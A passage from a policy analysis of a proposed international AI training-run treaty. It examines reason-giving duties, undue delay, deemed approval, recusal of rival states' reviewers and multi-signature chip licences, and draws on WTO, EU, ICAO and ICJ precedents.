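International trade law already requires governments to explain many refusals, though some of the duties are limited. The WTO's *Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures* covers goods that need a permit to enter a country. Under Article 3.5, an unsuccessful applicant "shall, on request, be given the reason therefor" and has a right of appeal or review under the importing state's own law. The authority must decide within 30 days if it considers applications as they arrive, or 60 if it considers them all together, unless something outside the state's control makes that impossible. It may not refuse an application over minor errors in the paperwork. A developer could use all of these rules, but the agreement does not say how detailed the reason must be, so the bad letter above arguably complies.

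The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires more. Article 5.2 covers government checks that imported products meet technical rules. The authority must promptly examine whether the file is complete and tell the applicant about every deficiency "in a precise and complete manner". It must send the results in the same form, "so that corrective action may be taken if necessary". If part of the file is defective, the authority must proceed with the rest as far as practicable at the applicant's request. It may demand only the information it needs, and it must explain any delay on request. An official who followed these rules would write something fairly close to the good letter, but would not have to record a dissent.

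Annex C of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) contains very similar duties. *Relevant provisions of the SPS Agreement* (Alcalá, 2022) lists five: to publish or communicate the processing time, check that the file is complete, send the results, keep working on defective applications, and report progress with an explanation of any delay. Annex C also requires states to complete their procedures "without undue delay", a phrase that has since led to litigation.

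In 2021 about 70 WTO members agreed on further rules for licensing services, such as banking or engineering. An authority that rejects an application should tell the applicant why, either unprompted or on request, and explain how to resubmit. But it need do so only "to the extent possible", a qualifier that a hostile reviewer could use to withhold an explanation. Under these rules, an earlier rejection should not by itself prevent a new application.

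All these rules bind national governments. EU law is a closer model for an international body because it binds the EU's own institutions, which must give reasons even if no one asks for them. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that "legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based". Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes reasons in the right to good administration, along with impartial treatment, a decision within a reasonable time, and a hearing before any individual measure that would harm the person concerned. The EU courts check whether the affected person can understand the decision and whether a judge can review it, but they do not expect an institution to answer every argument.

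EU courts can still be demanding about technical decisions. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The European Commission refused because it believed a European company made an equivalent instrument. That reason was technical in form, but it also suited the European manufacturer. The Court of Justice ruled the decision invalid because the Commission had relied on experts who lacked the necessary knowledge, had not given the university a proper hearing, and had not adequately explained its decision. State A would want protection against all three failures. A training treaty could combine the EU's automatic duty to give reasons with the detail of Article 5.2 and a deadline of a fixed number of days.

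### Reasons invented afterwards

Suppose the body sends the bad letter, State A appeals, and State B's reviewer then produces an 80-page analysis of transfer logs. Even if the analysis is excellent, it doesn't show why the body refused, only what the reviewer's lawyers could find afterwards.

American courts must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, under a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had to approve a utility company's reorganisation. The company's managers had bought shares in it while the plan was pending, and the Commission refused to let them benefit from those shares in the same way as other shareholders. It based this refusal on principles it believed the courts had laid down, but the Supreme Court found that they had not. The Commission's lawyers offered a better argument, based on its own experience of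 reorganisations, but the Court would not consider it because the Commission had not given that reason when it made its decision. The EU has a similar rule. In *Michel* (1981), which concerned a candidate shut out of a recruitment competition at the European Parliament, the Court of Justice held that an institution that gave no reasons for a decision cannot normally fix this by supplying them during the court case.

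In the American case, the Commission then reconsidered the matter and reached the same result, this time giving the argument from experience as its reason. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, so the managers' earlier victory had gained them only a four-year delay. The same could easily happen to State A's developer, and much sooner, since the body could rewrite its letter in a week.

Setting aside a refusal because its written reasons are inadequate need not allow a dangerous training run to go ahead. The panel can keep the run on hold and give the body ten days to decide again. This protects the public, but the developer would bear the expense of keeping staff, chips and I.T. systems waiting, so the second decision needs its own short deadline.

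Late reasons can still be evidence of pretext. Judge Lin counted the government's belated justification in the Anthropic case as a sign of it. An appeal panel could treat the 80 pages the same way. It would refuse to uphold the decision based on them, but would ask why nobody had written them earlier.

### Whether having to explain changes the decision

Having to give reasons might also improve the decision itself, if reviewers think harder when they know they will have to justify it. Tetlock tested this idea in *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) by having participants read conflicting evidence about a defendant's guilt. Participants who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling participants that they would have to justify their verdict removed this bias, but only if they were told before they read the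 evidence.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this experiment and many others in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They found that only some kinds of accountability made people think more carefully and self-critically. It helped if people knew, before making up their minds, that they would have to explain their decision. It also helped if their audience was well informed, had an opinion they didn't know, and cared about accuracy and how they had reached the decision. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to move towards it. People who had already committed themselves put their effort into defending their position.

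A reviewer from State B has two audiences. An independent appeal panel fits the description of a helpful audience quite well. The reviewer's own ministry, which may decide on their next job, does not, and the reviewer already knows its opinion. The experiments also mostly gave ordinary participants low-stakes tasks and measured the errors of people who were trying to get the answer right. They are therefore decent evidence that a duty to give reasons would help an honest reviewer who reads a rival's file too suspiciously, but poor evidence about a reviewer acting on instructions. Timing matters for the honest reviewer, so the body should announce the duty before anyone opens the file and have each reviewer draft reasons before the body votes.

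Accountability can also make people timid. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, asked participants to act as regulators deciding about a drug that would help many patients and harm some. Those who expected to justify their decision favored the status quo more and were more inclined to postpone the choice or pass it to someone else. For a training run, the status quo is that the run has not started. Requiring reviewers to give reasons without setting a deadline could therefore cause more delay, even from reviewers who don't want to obstruct.

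### Refusal by delay: *EC–Biotech*

In the late 1990s the European Communities, the part of what is now the EU that handled trade, stopped giving final approval to genetically modified products, without passing a law to that effect. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until there were new rules on labelling and on tracing products through the food chain. Officials still examined applications, but applicants received no final decision.

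The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in May 2003. The European Communities categorically denied that a moratorium existed. The US Trade Representative's case history, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, reports that the panel found one had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003. The WTO's summary, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, explains that the moratorium was general because it applied to every pending application, and *de facto* because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel attributed it to the five governments "and/or" the Commission. State A might also struggle to work out who was holding up its file, but a panel that can examine the pattern of results doesn't need to know.

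*WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007) explains that the panel interpreted "undue delay" in Annex C as an unjustifiable loss of time, and gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. A government may take the time it reasonably needs to be confident that a product meets its requirements. The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product applications it examined. One of the others, for a transgenic potato, had been pending for more than seven years, but the complainants had not shown that the delay was unjustified.

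The panel considered two general excuses for the moratorium, both of which State B's reviewer could adapt. The first was that the existing legislation was inadequate and better rules were on the way. The panel answered that rules not yet adopted were not requirements, and that the Communities could have approved products with conditions attached. The second was that the science was still developing, so caution was needed. The panel accepted that a regulator may be cautious, but only within reasonable limits, since otherwise caution would "swallow the discipline". The Communities could still have reached a decision on incomplete science, even if that decision was a refusal. AI safety science will be incomplete for a long time, so a training treaty would need the same rule, under which a reviewer who thinks the evidence is too weak should refuse and say so.

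The Communities also cited the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a separate treaty that allows 270 days for a decision and longer if the importing state requests more information. The panel disregarded the protocol because not every WTO member had joined it.

The panel classified the moratorium as a decision about procedure, so the Communities did not have to assess the products' risks to justify it. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, objects that the moratorium amounted to a ban on marketing any biotech product. If a training treaty made the same distinction, a body could avoid giving State A a full explanation for refusing a run by stalling instead, because it would then only have to justify the delay. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the body to give full reasons if a run was still undecided after a fixed date.

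### What counts as undue

A later WTO panel set out the test more fully in *US – Animals* (2015), a dispute about Argentine beef. The complaining state must first show a delay, meaning time lost through "inaction or inability to proceed", and then that the delay was undue. A delay is justified if the applicant caused it, if the regulator needed the time to check compliance with adequate confidence, or if important new information arrived late, but the regulator must eventually approve or refuse the application.

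A WTO panel ruled against the United States over its handling of Argentina's application to export fresh beef from its northern region. Argentina applied in November 2002. For nearly four years the two sides exchanged questions and answers, and American inspectors visited twice. Argentina had outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease in 2003 and 2006, and a strike at its veterinary service in between. The panel thought the pace in this period was reasonable, apart from the 13 months Argentina took to answer one set of questions. After a visit in September 2006, the United States did not communicate about the application for almost four years. When Argentina complained, the United States replied that it was drafting a rule to allow the imports. In 2011 it told a WTO committee that the risk analysis was complete. It still issued no decision, and in November 2012, with the dispute already under way,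 it suggested another visit.

State A could use this method to challenge a long silence, since the panel went through the chronology gap by gap and asked what the regulator had been doing. The method is much weaker against a reviewer who asks a new question every week, because there may never be a gap. The outbreaks gave the Americans real reasons for their early questions, but a reviewer of containment evidence could find an equally plausible reason for more questions whenever anyone published a new attack on data centres. A training treaty would have to require the body to send all its questions together, by a set date, and to justify any it added later.

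The WTO cases were also far too slow to help a developer. In *EC–Biotech*, the panel's members were appointed nearly ten months after the complaint, by which time State A's six-month lead would have gone. The panel circulated its report in September 2006, more than three years after the complaint. The parties then agreed on a period for the Communities to comply and extended it several times. In a WTO (2010) news item from December 2010, the EU said 34 products had been authorised since the panel was set up, and the United States complained that the EU had approved none since August.

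European officials kept missing the legal deadlines for decisions on genetically modified (GM) products. ISAAA's *Documented Delays in EU Approval of GM Products* (2012) cites an example from the industry group EuropaBio, in which the Commission took 1,452 days to schedule a committee vote on a type of maize, when the limit was three months. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Does EU’s delay in approving GMO imports constitute ‘maladministration?’* (2016) reports that the European Ombudsman later found maladministration because the Commission had repeatedly missed its legally binding deadlines for import applications between 2012 and 2014. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, and the deadlines did little for these applicants because missing them had no consequence.

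### The price of a 90-day delay

Suppose State A's developer has set aside 100,000 chips for its training run, and that each chip costs $2 an hour to rent. The price is an assumption, but the arithmetic is easy to redo with another:

100,000 chips × $2 × 24 hours = $4.8 million a day

Over 90 days this comes to $432 million. Each extra week of questions costs the developer up to $33.6 million, while State B uses little more than its reviewer's time.

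The $432 million is an upper bound on the value of the lost computing time, because the developer can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, or rent them out. If it recovers three-quarters of that value, the loss falls to $108 million. Neither figure includes the lead that the developer loses to State B, which may be worth more than the chips.

A predictable delay harms the developer much less. If every review takes 30 days, the developer can apply 30 days before the chips become available and lose almost nothing. It cannot plan around a review that takes 30 days for one applicant and 120 for another, so a firm 60-day limit might suit it better than a 30-day limit that the body can extend at will.

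### When silence counts as consent

The simplest way to enforce a deadline is deemed approval, a rule that silence past the date counts as consent. Under an earlier version of MIRI's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a training run was approved if the international agency did not respond within 30 days. But the agency could extend the period by giving notice that it needed more time. These extensions "are not limited" under the draft, and the agency did not have to explain what the extra time was for. A state could appeal against excessive delay to the agency's Director or its Executive Council.

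The rule therefore protects State A's developer from an agency that forgets about it, but gives little protection from one that wants to stop it, because a reviewer could delay approval indefinitely without refusing it by arranging for the agency to send a short notice every month. The later draft by Scher and colleagues has no time limit, which at least avoids leading developers to expect protection they wouldn't get.

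The thalidomide case illustrates the risk of banning extensions to review deadlines. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to make American developers obtain authorisation before large training runs, notes that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. If the agency did nothing, the manufacturer could start selling. When a company applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide as a sedative, Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, found the evidence inadequate and asked for more. Each time she found the application incomplete, the 60 days began again. The company complained about her to her superiors. While she was still asking questions, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress extended the period to 180 days and stopped treating the agency's silence as approval.

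To the company, Kelsey's conduct must have looked very like obstruction. She would probably have passed the WTO test, because she had asked for proper evidence of safety and the company, which had not supplied it, was responsible for the lost time. A training treaty could build on that by stopping the clock only while the developer had a specific, written question to answer. The clock would start again when the developer answered. A reviewer who thought the answer inadequate could refuse approval and explain why, or ask somebody outside the review for more time.

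The law can respond to a missed deadline in ways other than deemed approval. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which governs customs procedures, treats a failure to decide as a decision that the applicant can challenge where national law provides for this. Alternatively, a state may let a court or another authority order customs to decide promptly. Such an order would suit training runs better than deemed approval, because a missed deadline alone would not allow a dangerous run to start. But it would only be useful if the developer could get it within days. Under the seabed regime's compromise, a mining plan can be approved by silence if an expert commission has already recommended it.

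Deemed approval could still be useful for paperwork. The European Commission has proposed that the initial administrative stage of a clinical trial application should count as complete once a short deadline has passed. BEUC, a consumer group, welcomes faster trials in *Key point for consumers Biotech Act I* (2026), but wants authorities always to check that an application is complete. A similar rule for training runs seems to carry little risk, provided that it only starts the time limit for the safety review and reviewers can still ask for a missing annex. Without such a rule, a reviewer could avoid every later deadline by never accepting that the file was complete.

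### The well-written pretext

With a good engineer's help, a reviewer from State B can find a fault in almost any containment plan and describe it accurately in the style of the good letter. A duty to give reasons will not expose this reviewer's motive. A clever official may even come to prefer the duty, since a detailed refusal looks more respectable than a vague one.

But a detailed reason also binds the body in later cases. A refusal for "insufficient evidence" sets no standard, whereas a finding that 60 days between log reviews is too long applies to the next developer as well, including State B's own. State B's reviewer would therefore have to choose objections based on standards that State B's developers could also meet.

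The developer can also fix a specific defect. If it starts reviewing its logs every 14 days, State B has gained only a week or two of delay from the objection. To gain six months, the reviewer would have to keep raising new objections. The treaty can make this hard by requiring the body to put all its objections in the first letter and allowing later ones only if they rest on information that was not available before. There has to be an exception for a grave danger that the reviewers missed, because a panel could hardly order them to ignore it, but they should then have to explain how they missed it. An honest reviewer might do this once, but a panel could reasonably suspect bad faith by the third time.

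A court can also reject a reason that is adequate on paper. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before him could have supported adding the question. But the record showed that he had wanted it since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back. The government then dropped the question because it had to start printing the forms, so the delay, unusually, hurt the side that had given the bad reason.

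Internal documents helped the challengers win. A panel judging State B's reviewer would need similar access to drafts and messages, but State B would presumably keep the most revealing ones in its own capital.

Some pretexts would survive these safeguards. Suppose State B's developer already owns a data centre inside a mountain, and the body decides that every large run needs one. The requirement is clear and has some safety value, but State A's developer would need two years to build such a site. The body could still explain its decision fully in writing, answer each of the developer's arguments, and meet the deadline.

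## Recusal of reviewers from competitor states

Recusal means that a decision-maker with an interest in the outcome stays out of the decision, either voluntarily or because the treaty requires it. If the body decided that every large training run needed a data centre inside a mountain, State A would find the rule hard to challenge afterwards. It would be easier to keep State B from helping to write the rule.

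### States, citizens and individuals

A treaty could take away State B's vote on the council that approves training runs. It could bar State B's citizens from the team of engineers who examine State A's file. It could also disqualify anyone, from any country, with a personal or commercial stake in the result.

These rules exclude different people. Suppose an engineer left State B as a child and has taught in Canada for twenty years. If she kept her old passport, a citizenship rule bars her, though she may feel no loyalty to State B. The citizenship rule would allow a Swiss consultant who earns half his income from State B's leading developer, and only a rule on personal conflicts would bar him. Neither rule affects State B's ambassador, who sits on the council and votes as the government instructs.

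The WTO applies a citizenship rule to the panels that hear trade disputes. Article 8.3 of its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* excludes "citizens of Members whose governments are parties to the dispute or third parties", unless the parties agree otherwise. Third parties are states that have told the WTO they have a substantial interest in the case. A footnote extends the ban to all members of a customs union, so when the EU is a party, citizens of all 27 member states are excluded. Citizenship is a crude test of loyalty, but it is much easier to check than loyalty itself, and the exception lets the parties keep an expert they both trust. Panellists may be serving government officials, but they sit as individuals, and governments must not instruct them.

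Personal conflicts are harder to police, partly because they tend to come up late. In early 2020 the United States objected to an appeal ruling on American duties on Canadian paper, alleging that one of the judges, who came from China, was affiliated with the Chinese government. WITA's *WTO dispute settlement* says Canada and China thought the rules required members to adopt the ruling unless they all opposed it. The WTO's website treats it as adopted. The judges had already finished their work when the United States objected, so upholding the objection would have meant discarding the ruling. A training treaty should make reviewers disclose their shareholdings, past employers and job offers before they see the file, and give State A a few days to object.

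A strong opinion about AI is different from a conflict of interest. A reviewer who has campaigned against all frontier training would presumably refuse State B's developer too, so refusing State A's developer would be over-cautious rather than political. State A would have a better complaint if the reviewer had already said publicly that this particular run should not go ahead.

### Taking away a state's vote

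Article 27(3) of the UN Charter provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in the Security Council, but only on decisions about the peaceful settlement of disputes, under Chapter VI and Article 52(3). Parties can still vote on decisions under Chapter VII, which the Council uses to impose sanctions and other compulsory measures. In July 2015, Russia vetoed a Chapter VII resolution to create a tribunal for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, although several governments already blamed forces that Russia supported. A training treaty would have the same flaw if it made rivals abstain on requests for information but let them vote on refusals.

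The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than a ban on voting, because it also keeps the two states involved out of the discussion. Under the convention, one state can demand a challenge inspection, a search at short notice of a site in another state. Article IX(17) gives the convention's Executive Council 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all the Council's members, and "neither the requesting nor the inspected State Party shall participate in such a decision". No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so how well the rule works is unknown.

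Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, a member of the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization may not vote on "any dispute to which it is a party". It may still argue its case before the Council.

None of these rules would remove State B from the review of State A's application if a training treaty copied them. They apply to states that are parties to a dispute or that have requested an inspection. State B has filed nothing and is only a member of the body that received State A's application. The treaty would therefore have to exclude it for being a competitor, which is a much vaguer criterion.

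### The ICAO Council: Qatar's airspace

ICAO's Council is the best example of recusal in a body made up of governments. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar and closed their airports and airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar complained to the Council that October. The four states objected that the real dispute concerned matters outside aviation law, including Qatar's alleged breaches of its counter-terrorism obligations, and that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. On June 29, 2018 the Council, which then had 36 member states, rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions.

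Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sat on the Council but could not vote, which left 33 of its 36 members entitled to vote. The Council still required 19 votes to uphold the objections, a majority of all 36. The four objecting states said that 17 should be enough, a majority of the 33. The objections received only four votes, so the choice of threshold made no difference, but it would in a close case. If the threshold stays the same when a member steps aside, the recusal has the same effect as a vote against the proposal.

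The four states appealed to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). They complained that the Council had not deliberated, had given no reasons, and had voted by secret ballot although they had asked for an open vote. In *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2020), the judges unanimously dismissed the appeal. They treated the Council's jurisdiction as an objective question of law, decided it themselves, and reached the same conclusion as the Council. They held that the procedure had not prejudiced "in any fundamental way the requirements of a just procedure", but added that they could deal better with future appeals if the Council gave its reasons. An ICAO working group later took the judgments into account when it redrafted the Council's rules for disputes.

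State A could not count on its case being resolved so simply. Judges can interpret a treaty themselves, but they would have to repeat much of the review to decide whether containment evidence is good enough. So if the vote on a training run was unfair, an appeal court could not easily find that the result was right anyway.

The judges also pointed out that the Council consists of state representatives "rather than of individuals acting independently in their personal capacity". Judge Franklin Berman developed the point in a separate opinion, which the ICJ (2020) published with its judgment in a companion case, arguing that the Council's nature, composition, way of working and own rules all showed that it was not a judicial organ. Article 84 barred the states in the dispute from voting, but the other 33 members were also governments with their own oil contracts and alliances in the Gulf. Because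 the ballot was secret, nobody can check whether those interests affected the vote.

### The ICAO Council: MH17

Flight MH17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia in March 2022. On May 12, 2025, the ICAO Council voted that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under air law. According to ICAO (2025), this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. The Council issued its formal decision on June 30.

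Russia had already lost its seat in the Council's 2022 election, so recusal did not affect its vote. Australia was a member but could not vote because it was a party to the case. Malaysia, also a member, had not joined the case, so Article 84 left it free to vote. Yet its national airline had lost the aircraft, dozens of its citizens had died, and it belonged to the group of countries running the criminal investigation. Malaysia might well have judged the evidence fairly, but no sensible court would accept a juror with such close ties to a case. State A's treaty would have the same gap if it disqualified only states that had formally taken sides.

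Russia appealed to the ICJ on September 18, 2025. The American Society of International Law reports that Russia's main argument is that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict. Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the finding that it was responsible for the acts, which suggests that the Council gave reasons for its decision this time. AP (2025) reports that the Russian foreign ministry also alleged "fatal procedural violations".

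Neither side has changed its view since. In September 2026, the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine described the Council's finding and a similar one by the European Court of Human Rights as "major steps towards truth, justice and accountability" (Government.nl, *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States*, 2026). In November, Russia still said that its appeal would expose the bias of the investigators and courts that had blamed it, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026).

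Under Article 86 of the convention, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces, an appeal suspends a Council decision of this kind until the court rules. Iran used the same right of appeal to challenge a Council decision of March 2025, in a case about a Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down in 2020 (ICJ, *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom*, 2025).

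ICAO's members can also exclude a state from the Council by not electing it. In November 2026, Russia did not stand for the Council after Ukraine, the United States and European countries jointly opposed it, according to the Ukrainian agency УНН's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026). This method avoids having to define a competitor, but it removes a state from every decision, including those in which it has no conflict of interest. A body for training runs could also hardly expect the United States or China to obey it if it excluded them.

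### Adding a judge instead of removing one

The court hearing these appeals takes the opposite approach and, under Article 31 of the ICJ's Statute, lets judges sit in cases that involve their own country. If the court has a judge from only one side, the other side may choose a judge for that case. If it has none from either side, both may choose one. States with the same interest choose jointly. In the Qatar appeal, the four governments chose Berman after their first choice resigned, and Qatar chose Yves Daudet. Berman voted to dismiss the appeal brought by the governments that chose him, but he cast the only vote against the court's further holding that the Council had jurisdiction.

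Most judges in that position seem less detached. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, analysed the court's voting record and found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appointed them. But two biased judges on opposite sides do limited damage when the court decides by simple majority and a dozen or more others are voting.

Reviewers from competitor states do more damage if approval needs a two-thirds majority. Suppose five reviewers examine State A's file: one from State A, one from State B and three from neutral countries. Approval then takes four votes. If State B's reviewer refuses, all three neutral reviewers must approve, so State B needs to persuade only one of them to stop the run. If the reviewers from States A and B both step aside, approval takes two of the three neutral votes, and State B must persuade two reviewers.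 A treaty that borrows Article 31 should therefore also borrow the simple majority.

One advantage of the balanced panel is that State B's own engineer could report home that the other reviewers had read the file properly. A government that distrusts the process may believe its own engineer even if it wouldn't believe three neutral ones.

### When one recusal is not enough

In a larger council, recusing only the rival state may help little. Suppose the international body has 15 member states and approval takes two-thirds of the votes cast. Nine members vote to approve State A's run, and the rival, State B, votes against it with five allies. If only State B is recused, the run gets nine of 14 votes, which is still less than two-thirds.

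Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal passes only if it gets at least twice as many votes for as against, so nine votes can beat four but not five. The table also shows what happens if State A, one of the nine, has to recuse itself because it is the applicant's home state, and if the treaty requires two-thirds of all members instead of two-thirds of votes cast, so that approval always takes ten votes.

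| Who steps aside | For | Against | Share in favour | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds of all 15 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 6 | 60% | Refused | Refused |
| State B | 9 | 5 | 64% | Refused | Refused |
| State B and one ally | 9 | 4 | 69% | Approved | Refused |
| State B and State A | 8 | 5 | 62% | Refused | Refused |
| State B, one ally and State A | 8 | 4 | 67% | Approved, just | Refused |

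Recusing only State B changes nothing, because its five allies are enough to block the run. Recusing one ally as well would get the run approved, so the two sides would fight over which ally to recuse and on what grounds. If the threshold is a share of all members, as at ICAO, recusals cannot help State A, because it never has more than nine votes.

It is hard to say whether an ally of State B should have to step aside, because it may vote with State B on instruction or because it read the same file and agreed. Posner and de Figueiredo found little or no evidence that ICJ judges favour their countries' military allies, which is mildly reassuring. But those judges serve nine-year terms and take no instructions, whereas a council delegate can lose their post for voting against instructions.

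Making approval the default would protect State A better than recusal would. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council oppose it. If the training council needed a two-thirds vote to refuse a run, State B and its five allies could not block one. But Scher and colleagues would surely reject this rule, because six members friendly to a reckless developer could then push a dangerous run through. The other nine members would fall short of the ten votes needed to refuse it.

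Seabed mining law has a compromise that addresses both worries better. If an expert commission recommends a mining plan, the International Seabed Authority's council needs a two-thirds majority to reject it. A training body could adopt the same rule, so that a bloc of six could neither overturn the experts' approval nor force a run past their objections. State B would then focus on who sits on the expert commission, where rules on citizenship and personal conflicts would matter more than voting rules.

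### Licences that need several signatures

Chips might one day enforce these decisions directly. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can block work that breaks the rules. A group of states could set those rules, including one that requires several states to approve any large training run. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the technology still has serious problems to solve, and early versions might be less secure.

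A simple version would be a "k-of-n" licence. Each of n states holds a secret signing key. The developer sends them a short file that names the run and gives its size, the chips it will use and the date permission expires. States that approve the run sign the file. The second processor in each chip checks the signatures and lets the run start if at least k are valid.

If k of n states must sign to approve a run, any n − k + 1 states can block it by not signing. With 15 keys and k set at 10, six states can block a run, which is the size of State B's bloc in the table. Lowering k to 8 would mean State B needed eight states to block a run, but it would also let eight states, rather than ten, approve a reckless one. Each extra state needed to block a run means one fewer needed to approve one. The MIRI draft's pair of inspectors works like a 2-of-2 licence, so either inspector can block alone.

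Recusal fits badly into such a scheme. A chip can detect that State B's signature is missing, but not whether State B refused, lost its key or had to step aside. If State B steps aside from a 10-of-15 licence, State A still needs ten signatures, from fewer possible signers. To match the third row of the table, the chips would have to accept nine signatures out of 13 for this one application, and a party whose instructions they are built to accept would have to authorise the change.

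The appeal panel could hold a key that stands in for missing signatures, so that a developer that won its appeal could start training. Without such a key, State A might win its appeal and still be unable to run its 100,000 chips. But the key would make the panel a target for theft and bribery, so each member should probably hold only part of it.

Expiry dates give a rival state another way to obstruct training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they install an update about every three months. If licences also expired that often, State B's bloc could let a run begin and then refuse to renew the licence halfway through, when State A's developer had most to lose. A licence should last for the whole run, with a separate and more demanding procedure for emergency stops.

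### The right to reject an inspector

Treaties that send inspectors into a country often let that country reject individual inspectors. State A would want this right because a reviewer who visits its data centre could be a spy, but the right can also weaken inspections.

The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it assigns there, and the state can later withdraw that consent. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors, who were reportedly French and German. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran described the move as a response to political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Grossi conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency formally allowed the decision, but called it disproportionate and unprecedented. If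 repeated refusals obstruct inspections, he can take the matter to the agency's board, which is made up of governments.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits when a state may object to inspectors. A state may reject them when it sees the list of candidates, or later by giving notice, but once it learns of a particular inspection, it may not remove anyone from the team. The team for a challenge inspection cannot include citizens of the requesting state or the inspected state. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees.

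Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed the safeguards. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and the Technical Body works with governments to keep lists of approved people ready. The draft has no rule for what happens if the inspected state approves nobody. Each inspection also needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, which the convention forbids.

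The draft also lets a state reject inspectors in some roles but not others. The United States could turn down a particular Chinese inspector for a surprise visit to a suspected secret site, but Article IV gives it no right to reject the Chinese inspector who can veto an American company's declared training run.

A right to reject reviewers would be less dangerous before a training run than it was in Iran, where centrifuges could keep spinning after the inspectors lost their accreditation. State A's developer cannot start training until someone has reviewed its file, so State A would delay only its own developer by rejecting reviewers. The treaty could let State A strike two names from a list without explanation, and more if it shows a conflict of interest, before the body appoints the team. Once training begins, removing an inspector would no longer delay the developer, so State A should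 have to pause the run until a replacement arrives.

### Who counts as a competitor

A competitor state is one whose government or firms stand to gain if State A's training run is stopped or delayed. This definition, read literally, covers almost every country with an AI industry. France is an ally of the United States, but a French developer might still gain customers if an American one were delayed by a year. If every state with something to gain had to recuse itself, the council might have too few members left to meet.

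Other states gain from approval. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, so a Qatari reviewer would have a reason to favour an Anthropic training run and perhaps to find fault with one of OpenAI's. State A's closest allies may expect early access to its model. If recusal removes only reviewers whose states gain from refusal, State B will object, with some justification, that the treaty has biased the panel towards approval.

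A narrow numerical test would be easier to apply. Each January, the body could publish a list of states whose developers had applied in the past two years for approval of a training run at least a tenth as large as the biggest one approved. Listed states would step aside from reviewing each other's applications, as would any state that owned more than a small share of the applicant. At present the list might contain little more than the United States and China. The test would miss a state that has no AI developer but depends on a competitor of the applicant's state for loans and weapons. However, nobody could rewrite the test after seeing a particular application.

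In the remaining cases, an independent official could recuse a member who had taken instructions from State B, but proof would be scarce. If an ally of State B voted against State A three times in a row, the reason might be loyalty to State B or three poor applications from State A.

Alternatively, the treaty could follow the WTO and treat any state that formally objects to a run as a third party with no vote. State B would then have to choose between arguing against the run and voting on it. This rule would work best if members could not refuse a run on grounds that nobody had raised openly, since otherwise State B could keep quiet and vote no.

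### Where the experts would come from

When an American or Chinese developer applies, both the United States and China would recuse themselves, one as the applicant's home state and the other as a competitor. So the countries that know most about frontier training would take part in almost none of the important decisions.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred at most are critical to frontier development. The companies they count are American or Chinese. A recusal rule based on citizenship rather than employer would still leave many researchers in California eligible, because they are citizens of countries whose reviewers would not have to step aside. But researchers often own shares in the companies they worked for. A reviewer who left OpenAI last year with a large shareholding is badly placed to judge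 Anthropic's application, whatever their citizenship. The body would have to pay well enough to attract such people and require them to sell their shares first.

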